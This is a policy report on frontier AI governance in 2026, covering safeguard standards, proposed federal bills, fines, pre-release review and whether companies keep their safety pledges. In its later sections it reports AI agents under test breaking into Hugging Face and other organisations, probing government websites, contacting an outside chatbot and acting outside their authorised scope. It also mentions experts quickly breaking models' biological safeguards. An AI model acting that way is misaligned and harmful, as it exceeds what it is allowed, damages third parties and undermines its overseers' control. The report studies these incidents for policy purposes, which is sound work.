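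A public standard for safeguards would have a similar effect. AISI's expert broke through one developer's biological safeguards in 10 minutes and another's in seven hours. Each developer could publish a framework, follow it and honestly report that it judged its safeguards adequate. A regulator that required safeguards to withstand 20 hours of expert attack would fail both systems.

Numbers like these are much harder to choose in a regulation than in an example. A trial would need about 400 novices to detect a rise from 10% to 20% four times out of five. The randomised trial of mid-2025 models had well under half that many. A company could also train a model to stay just below a published threshold. In biology, the regulator would probably have to rely on judgement, informed by intelligence it could not publish, and companies could reasonably complain that its decisions were unpredictable.

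For cyber risks, a regulator could test models with a simulated attack that has a clear result, but it would have to keep changing the test as models improved. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons before the rule binds anyone. A company could release two models in that time. A workable statute might let the regulator update tests quickly while requiring the full procedure for changes to the required level of protection.

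### The companies that ask for regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for American federal law within about a week of each other in June 2026. Both proposals would require large developers to test for severe biological and cyber risks, publish frameworks, accept outside assessment, secure their models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents. The companies disagree about what should happen when a model turns out to be dangerous.

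OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI eventually be required to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

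In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argues that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. One option it proposes is to let an agency bar a developer from releasing further models until it corrects a violation, such as giving evaluators too little time or access. Anthropic also suggests that the agency might have to go to court for each order and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of risk.

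Anthropic would also amend the state laws so that fines grow with a company's worldwide revenue and developers must report the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody was hurt. The duties would start at 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

Their other large disagreement is over state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic would allow this only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes, and would leave states free to act on everything else. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan written for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that Congress could override the state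 laws years before CAISI was able to do its new job. SB 53 is already in force, so developers would have fewer duties in that period than they have now. California and New York have adopted a milder way to avoid duplication. Their offices may accept federal incident reports in place of state ones if the federal rules are at least as strict.

Both companies would gain commercially from such a law. They already employ the evaluators and publish the documents, so most of the cost would fall on rivals catching up with them. Khan compares the audit and testing requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the RAISE Act, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that both welcomed similar rules in two large states.

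Still, some of what the companies ask for would hurt them. Revenue-based fines would cost the largest companies most, and Anthropic's outside evaluator could publish its disagreements with the company. The revenue and spending thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason for lawmakers themselves to write the thresholds and decide who pays for the tests, but a weak reason to reject duties that others also support.

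### How large a fine has to be

A fine's deterrent effect depends on its size and on the company's chance of being caught. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $40 billion is considering skipping a risk assessment and has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected penalty would be at most $100,000 under California's cap of $1 million, and at most $120 million under the EU's cap of 3% of turnover, which is $1.2 billion for this company.

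Suppose also that the assessment would delay a new model by a month and the model would raise the company's revenue by 5%. The delay would cost about $167 million in sales. California's fine could not deter a company that cared only about money, even if it was certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine would deter it if the chance of detection was above about 14%.

Real companies also worry about lawsuits, government contracts and their reputations, and a regulator might count several violations in a single incident. But regulators often fine companies less than the maximum. The Commission has at least shown that it will impose large fines on American companies. In July 2026 it imposed penalties of €890 million on Google under a different law, according to etailment.

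Legislators cut California's penalty cap from $10 million while the bill was in progress, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. With the original cap, the expected penalty in the example would still have been only $1 million. An earlier draft also required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Better detection would help as much as larger fines, at least where the fines are already large. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a violation. It also requires large developers to give those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Commission has also set up a whistleblower tool. Insiders matter most in biology, where outsiders are least likely to notice that a company has skipped an assessment.

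### The objection that disclosure is only paperwork

Critics argue that these laws mostly produce documents. As in Illinois, a company can comply with SB 53 by writing a lax framework and following it. It can also weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law may even encourage vague frameworks, because a company's lawyers will want fewer precise promises if it can be fined for breaking them.

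Supporters reply that mandatory disclosure restrains companies in ways that voluntary publication does not. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to mislead the public about whether it follows its framework, and a company that weakens a promise must do so where journalists, customers and rivals can see the change. This argument is weaker for biology, where companies are more likely to redact results for public safety. Khan proposes giving the regulator a confidential, unredacted copy and appointing someone to settle disputes about what a company may withhold.

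Another reply is that governments need the paperwork before they can write better rules. A regulator that had read three years of incident reports would know far more about where to set a threshold. California took this approach deliberately. After Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, an expert group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, and AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to put that advice into law. But the approach depends on early incidents being small enough to learn from, and the American definitions of a reportable incident exclude most small ones.

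The EU's rules are harder to dismiss as paperwork because the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk and can restrict or recall a model. These powers are untested, and they work only while the developer controls the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Recalling a closed model would reduce cyber risk more than biological risk, because a cyber attacker needs the model again for each new target, while someone who already has working instructions for a pathogen no longer needs it.

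## The case for government approval before release

Because a recall can come too late, supporters of the fifth position want the government to review a model before the developer can release it. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi said that both American and Chinese AI "should not be released until we know it's safe" (The Washington Times, 2025).

The case for requiring government approval is strongest for harms that nobody can undo and no company could pay for, such as a severe epidemic. Supporters add that voluntary tests miss the developers most likely to neglect safety. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Rep. Josh Gottheimer granted that responsible companies would work with the government, as Anthropic had over Mythos, but added that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm."

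### The precedent of medicines

American drug law once worked much as the main AI bill now would. Under a 1938 act, a company had to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but it could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor who reviewed the application, thought the safety evidence was poor. Each time the deadline approached, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days.

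By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress then abolished automatic approval, and a new drug now needs the FDA's explicit approval. Kelsey's caution is good evidence for advance review. The case also shows the danger of approving drugs by default when a deadline passes, because the law would have let thalidomide through if she had been less stubborn or unable to restart the review period.

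Aircraft need a certificate before they carry passengers, although the Boeing case showed that a regulator may leave much of the checking to the manufacturer. If an aircraft proves unsafe after approval, the regulator can ground it, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX for 20 months. No one can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, so the case for checking in advance is stronger for a model with dangerous biological capabilities than for an airliner.

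The comparison with drug approval is less helpful on what reviewers would measure and how long they would take. In a drug trial, doctors give the drug to people like those who will take it and count how many recover and how many fall ill. A model's worst harms would come from a handful of malicious users, and no trial can enrol them. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months. A company can accept that wait for a drug it will sell under patent for years, but a frontier model would probably be out of date by the end of it.

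### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, the developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment.

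The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill covers biology, which Executive Order 14409 does not mention. The agency would have 30 days for each review and could extend it once by another 30, New Jersey 101.5 reported in September in *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

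If the NSA recommended changes, the developer would generally have to make them before deploying the model. This would settle the disputes that voluntary testing leaves open. It would also give a recommendation the force of an order. A company told to block a whole category of biology questions would have to comply, hold the model back or go to court, and a lawsuit could easily last longer than the model stayed competitive.

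If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. That would protect companies from an agency that delays a decision indefinitely, but it would also let models through whenever the agency was short of staff. An official who was still unsure on day 59 would have good reason to send a sweeping recommendation to avoid losing control of the release. Much would depend on when the clock starts. If the regulations let the NSA reject an incomplete submission, it could restart the clock, as Kelsey did with thalidomide.

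The NSA is a natural choice to review cyber risks, where it already sets the threshold for a covered frontier model under the executive order. It would need help from the national laboratories and CAISI to review biological risks. Even 60 days would probably be too short for a laboratory trial with novices, so the agency would have to judge biological risk mostly from written questions, computer-based tasks and intelligence about what attackers lack. Gottheimer argues that outside testers have neither the capacity nor the security clearances to replace government reviewers.

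The definition of a substantial modification also matters. If it included new safeguards, a developer that discovered a jailbreak might have to wait two months to deploy a fix that took a day to make. If it excluded new tools, a company could get approval for a model that only answers questions and later let it operate a computer without new approval.

The bill would at least give developers a procedure and a time limit. They had neither in June 2026, when the administration used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models.

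### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, and China's rules

Congress has considered the idea. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises a December 2024 bill that would have created a federal office to review AI models and prohibited the deployment of risky ones. The bill never became law. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give that role to the Energy Department.

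Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the department would have 90 days to start a testing programme that includes some classified tests. Developers that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model parameters and details of the model's design. The tests would cover threats to critical infrastructure, weaponisation by foreign adversaries, loss of control, "scheming behavior", and harm to civil liberties and competition.

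A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, a model that raised revenue by 5% would bring in about $5.5 million a day, so the minimum fine alone would not stop a company that cared only about money.

The two bills also define the boundary of government control differently. Hawley and Blumenthal's would let developers deploy a model only if they take part in the programme, whereas Gottheimer and Lawler's would let them deploy it only if they carry out the reviewers' recommendations. Hawley and Blumenthal's computing threshold is easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. A capability threshold would follow the danger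 more closely, but developers could not be sure it applied to a model until someone had tested it.

China already requires a security assessment before some generative AI services launch to the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out the assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials also test the models themselves and can delay a launch by not accepting the filing.

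The accompanying technical standard is mostly about content. It lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. These tests would reveal little about whether a model could take over a network or guide someone through recovering a virus. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

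China's experience shows that a government can review many models before launch without stopping its companies from competing. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers could detect dangerous abilities in time, because checking a model's answers against a list of forbidden subjects is far easier than measuring how much the model would help an attacker.

### Releasing a dangerous model or delaying a useful one

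The Chinese standard sensibly limits both a model's failures to refuse and its unnecessary refusals. A government reviewer can also err in two ways, by approving a dangerous model or by delaying a useful one.

Reviewing a model before release is worthwhile if *p* × *c* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance that releasing the model without review leads to a disaster, *c* is the chance that a review would prevent that disaster, *H* is the harm the disaster would cause, and *D* is the harm the delay would cause.

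Suppose a 60-day delay costs $330 million, roughly what the $40 billion company would lose in sales, and a review would prevent half of all disasters. COVID-19 cost the world more than $10 trillion in lost output. The review would be worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic that costly were above about 1 in 15,000. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, at about $10 billion. For a cyberattack that costly, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 15.

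The difference is so large that the exact figures hardly matter. If the review caught only one biological disaster in 20, the break-even chance would still be about 1 in 1,500, and counting deaths as well as money would lower that threshold. But nobody knows whether the real chance for a given model is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, so supporters and opponents can accept the calculation and still disagree about the policy.

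Serious attacks are much more common in cyber than in biology, so a chance of 1 in 15 is plausible, and a power grid failure could cost far more than NotPetya. But delaying a model also does more harm in cyber, because defenders need it too. If late repairs cost another $1 billion, the break-even chance would rise to about 1 in 4. A long review of every model is therefore much easier to justify for biology than for cyber.

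Unfortunately, biology is also where the reviewers have the weakest tests. They could respond by asking for stronger safeguards around a narrow set of biological requests while letting the rest of the model be released. A mistaken objection would then only inconvenience some researchers.

Officials may worry more about approving a dangerous model than about delaying a useful one. Critics of the FDA have long complained that people blame it for approving a harmful drug but seldom notice the patients who died while waiting for a good one. An AI reviewer would face similar pressure after a cyberattack, when the public could see which model the attackers had used but not which hospitals an earlier release would have protected. Excessive caution would do less damage in biology than in cybersecurity, at least if reviewers kept their objections narrow.

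### A 60-day review and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single capability index. Models have led the index for a median of roughly 49 days, while a full review under the American AI Security Act could take 60 days.

If only one developer had to wait 60 days, its best model would more often than not lose the lead before anyone could buy it. But if every developer had to wait, all release dates would move back equally, and each model would lead for as long as before. Customers would always be using models two months older than without the rule. Foreign developers outside the rule would gain two months on American ones.

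Reviews of unequal length would distort competition more. If the NSA cleared one company's model in 30 days but took 60 days to clear a rival's, the rival would lose 30 days, or about 60% of a typical lead. The official who decides whether to extend a review could therefore determine much of a model's earnings. The bill would be fairer if it set out the grounds for an extension, such as an unresolved test result, and required the NSA to give the developer its reasons.

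The NSA would also have a heavy workload. If five developers each submitted a new or substantially modified model every seven weeks, it would have about six reviews under way at any time if each took 60 days, or about three if each took 30.

Developers can reduce the delay by submitting a model while they are still working on its safeguards. Reviewers would then spend part of their time testing a version that customers will never use, but this matters little for measuring what the model can do with its safeguards off. The reviewers could check the final safeguards in the last week or two.

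### Defenders, start-ups and free speech

The most practical objection is that a review keeps a new model from the people who would use it to repair software. Officials could let vetted defenders use the model during the review, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. Whether the American AI Security Act permits this may depend on how the regulations define "release".

Thalidomide shows why such an exception needs limits. While Kelsey held up the application, Richardson-Merrell gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, and about 20,000 patients received it. A company could similarly describe several hundred large customers as trusted partners. A cap on the number of partners and a public rule about who qualifies would make this harder. The exception would help much less in biology.

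Another objection is that approval would protect the companies already at the frontier. Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations probably costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so the paperwork alone would not keep many rivals out. Waiting would be harder on newcomers, because an established company can keep selling its previous model during a review, while a start-up whose only product is under review earns nothing. If the start-up spends $50 million a month, a 60-day review would cost it about $100 million. Shorter reviews for a developer's first covered model would help, though an inexperienced company's first model may deserve a closer look.

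Opponents could also challenge the law as a restriction on speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but accepted that the government may have more room to regulate code because code also performs tasks. The law on AI models is unsettled. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

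In a First Amendment challenge, the government would probably find it easier to defend a review of cyber capabilities than of biological ones, because a model that breaks into a network is acting rather than expressing an idea. A model that explains how to make a pathogen produces text, which is closer to what the amendment protects. Restricting such a model would require a stronger justification, though preventing mass deaths is about as strong as any a government could offer. A developer that publishes its model's parameters might also have a better First Amendment claim than one that sells access to a service.

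The Supreme Court has allowed some systems of advance review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, it held that the censor must decide within a short, fixed period and must go to court and prove its case to stop a film. The 30-day limit in the American AI Security Act would help meet the first condition. Anthropic's suggestion that an agency might have to go to court for each order would come closer to meeting the second, but would also make a quick decision harder.

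### Models already in use inside the company

Requiring approval before release does not prevent harm that a model causes before its developer tries to release it. For example, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during testing. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not have required a review of that model, because the bill's text on congress.wiki defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The American AI Security Act also ties its review to release or deployment.

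The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that would require developers to accept outside audits, takes a broader view, defining catastrophic risk to include dangers from a model's development, storage and use (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*). According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be valuable, but the secretary could use it only after learning of the danger, and an agent that has escaped onto the internet can do a lot of damage within hours.

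Congress could instead require a review before a company uses a powerful model widely within the company. This would be difficult because nobody can assess a model without running it. Drug law deals with a similar problem by regulating trials and sales separately. A company must notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug in people, and may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold.

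Government review of AI models could have two stages. A developer could test a new model freely in an isolated environment, but would need to notify the government before connecting it to the internet or using it across the company. Officials would then check the barriers around the model, the monitoring and the means of shutting it down. In the second stage, before release, they would check the safeguards against misuse by customers.

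Reviewing internal use would add most in cyber, where unreleased models have already broken into outside organisations. In biology, the main internal dangers are probably that someone steals the model or that an employee misuses it, so a release review backed by strong security would cover more of the risk. Reviewing internal use would also be more intrusive and expensive for developers, since they use unreleased models to do research. A 30-day wait before internal use could slow the development of the next model, whereas a wait before release mostly delays sales.

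### Prospects in the new Congress

Neither bill is likely to become law in its present form. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of both will have to reintroduce them after the new members take office in January 2027. Progress in the old Congress was slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that a House committee had approved 11 AI bills, none of which had reached the floor.

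After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican votes. That seems achievable, since one Republican, Hawley, has already sponsored a bill of this kind.

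The president's veto is a much higher barrier. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. President Trump's executive order disclaims any licensing scheme, and his term lasts as long as the new Congress does.

The Trump administration has changed course before. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that it dismissed national security concerns about AI for months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Supporters could also attach a review requirement to a bill the president badly wants, such as the annual defence bill, although Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 and Congress had to override him. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours much stronger regulation, suggests using such bills to secure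 proper funding for CAISI, a more modest goal. That funding would help prepare for government review, because the NSA would need CAISI's expertise to review models well.

Democrats also want different things. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, which goes well beyond a 60-day review. Rep. Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reports and audits. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

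Wiblin thinks overcoming the veto would probably take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, and he urges people to draft good legislation before one happens. The drug law of 1962 passed in much this way. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story reached the newspapers in July 1962. Congress passed the bill unanimously within three months.

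## Do companies keep their own rules when it costs them

Self-governance works only if companies follow their safety rules even when that means losing sales or falling behind a rival. Its supporters predict that they mostly will, because a company that breaks a public promise risks losing customers and staff and gives legislators a reason to act. Critics predict that companies will keep only the promises that barely affect their business and drop the rest, usually by rewriting a rule before it constrains them instead of openly breaking it.

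The best evidence therefore comes from rules that are expensive to follow. If a company publishes a test report it was happy to publish anyway, that does little to support either side.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a company could delay a new model to strengthen its safeguards. The delay would cost $300 million and cut the chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the delay would save society $1 billion, more than three times its cost. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. If it could pay at most $100 billion in damages, the same cut in risk would be worth only $100 million to it, so it would not delay.

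With these figures, the delay is good for society if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.03 percentage points, but it makes the company money only if it cuts that chance by more than 0.3 points. Between those two figures, a company that cared only about money would release the model too early, even if it had estimated the risk perfectly.

This gap is mainly a problem in biology. The company could pay in full for a cyberattack that did $10 billion of damage, if a court could link the attack to its model.

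Real managers also care about more than money, including their own families' safety in a pandemic, and a reputation for caution can win customers. But competition gives companies less reason to delay a release. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a delay prevents less harm and loses more sales. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wants government to build on company frameworks, but accepts that competition may pressure companies to release models that cross their own risk thresholds.

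Spending commitments add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years, and a company generally has to keep paying for computers while a model's release is delayed.

### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications through the end of 2024 for evidence of each. OpenAI met 25 of the 30, or 83%. The average score was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

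The companies did worst on protecting model parameters from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the White House's list, which included biological and cyber threats.

A company that guarded its parameters well but said nothing about it would have scored zero, so the low marks partly measure secrecy. Some of the high marks are too generous, since several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and video because they didn't make any. The main limitation for judging whether companies keep costly rules is that none of the 30 indicators required a company to delay a model.

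Companies' commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

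Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve that had published a framework. This is a poor result, because writing a document is much easier than delaying a model. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the original sixteen had failed to keep some part of the promise, and its highest grade was a B-.

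*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

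These scores rate only what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company could score well and then ignore its promises. Stelling and colleagues found one apparent breach, in which Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

xAI's case fits the critics' prediction even better. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but the order of events is what one would expect if it had dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them.

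The newest ratings found for this report are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale technological risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

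The overall scores of the top three companies had barely changed since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ for assessing the risks of their models. Anthropic's grade for its written framework rose from a C+ to a B-, even though reviewers criticised the company for retreating from its promise to pause. A framework can become more detailed and less binding at the same time. However, the panel had also gained a member, so a change of one or two steps may mean little.

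The panel found that none of the companies had run a trial with people to measure uplift from the flagship models under review. Such trials are slow and expensive. It also found that OpenAI had disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The panel's overall grades are a less reliable guide to promise-keeping than these findings, because one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which none of these companies had promised to do.

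All these studies rely heavily on what companies choose to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standard external audit exists.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company had committed to stop both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

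Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. That month, Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

A member of Anthropic's staff defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post points out that the policy had always allowed revision and had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. So Anthropic did not break its rule. The Seoul commitments also let signatories change their approach if they publicly explained why, which Anthropic did.

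Anthropic reasonably argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, but every developer can make the same argument. If three companies in a close race each promise to pause only when they have a clear lead, none of them will pause. Such a promise also stops applying when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without action by regulators. This is awkward for supporters of self-governance, because the leaders of two companies they would rely on doubt that it can bring about a pause.

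*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting those additions as changes lowers that share to just under half.

Anthropic made 86 material changes in moving to version 3.0. It weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Zhu judged that Anthropic did not identify 27 of the changes, even in general terms, in its own account of the revision. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

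These figures count trivial and grave changes equally, and some of the weakened rules may have been bad ones. AI models helped classify the changes and ran all the consistency checks, and no second person classified the changes independently. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the tendency to weaken rules still appeared when different models repeated part of the work.

In biology, the clearest test of a burdensome rule came in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, gave enough help with weapons to require ASL-3 safeguards under its policy, so it applied them as a precaution. The safeguards used computing power and led the model to refuse some questions. But version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect eight days before the release, relaxed a less visible requirement that would have been hard to meet in time. The safeguards against theft no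 longer had to stop certain insiders with access to the systems that process the model. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the changes.

### The pauses of 2026

The same year Anthropic dropped its pledge, companies made several decisions that must have cost them a lot. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in cyber, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a Critical model during development, so the company was following an expensive rule before it was sure the rule applied.

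OpenAI then paused, for two weeks, part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it stopped most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Shortly afterwards it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

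Anthropic wrote in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

The $40 billion company in the earlier example lost about $167 million in sales for each month it went without a new model. Companies therefore probably do sometimes accept losses this large for safety, contrary to what some critics say.

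The pauses are weaker evidence that companies will hold back when nobody is watching. Most of them followed a public break-in, when senators, regulators and customers were asking questions, and a company that carried on as normal might have lost more than it gained. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix its model first, because few businesses would want to give a model that acts outside its instructions access to their systems.

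None of these pauses was a response to biological risk. They show that companies will delay a model they cannot control, but they are weaker evidence of whether companies would delay a model that follows instructions and is dangerous because a few users might misuse it. Such a model could help someone make a pathogen and still work perfectly for everyone else.

The companies also decided when each pause should end. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. It said in September that it would resume the work it had stopped once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but no outside body had to agree. Anthropic's pause also reduced outside testing while it lasted, though it may have been the only safe choice until the test environments were secure.

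### Who disclosed the agent incidents, and when

A company can also avoid the burden of a rule by not disclosing a failure. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were each testing got into other organisations' systems, give some evidence on whether companies do this.

| Incident | When it happened | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July |
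| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government websites | Summer | OpenAI, late September |
| OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September |

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents had probably done it. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. On 26 August it published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own. Six weeks is fairly quick for a full account of a complicated incident. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate and publish, though no law clearly required it to.

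The earlier delay was more serious. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If they had investigated it fully at the time, they might have prevented the break-in.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar cases. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. It announced the first three on 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported, apparently without anyone having accused it. This is good evidence that Anthropic will report embarrassing facts about itself. But the company had missed break-ins dating back to April, and might have gone on missing them if OpenAI had stayed silent.

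The late-September disclosures differ greatly in how soon they followed the incidents. OpenAI reported the contact with the outside chatbot within five days, according to Press Trust of India. It disclosed the probing of government websites at about the same time, but the Associated Press dated those incidents to the summer. The first report may have been faster because the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August helped it notice the contact sooner.

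The main failure in these cases seems to have been poor detection, and concealment played a smaller part, if any. A promise to report incidents is worth little unless the company also pays for the monitoring needed to find them. A reporting law has the same weakness unless it sets a standard for monitoring.

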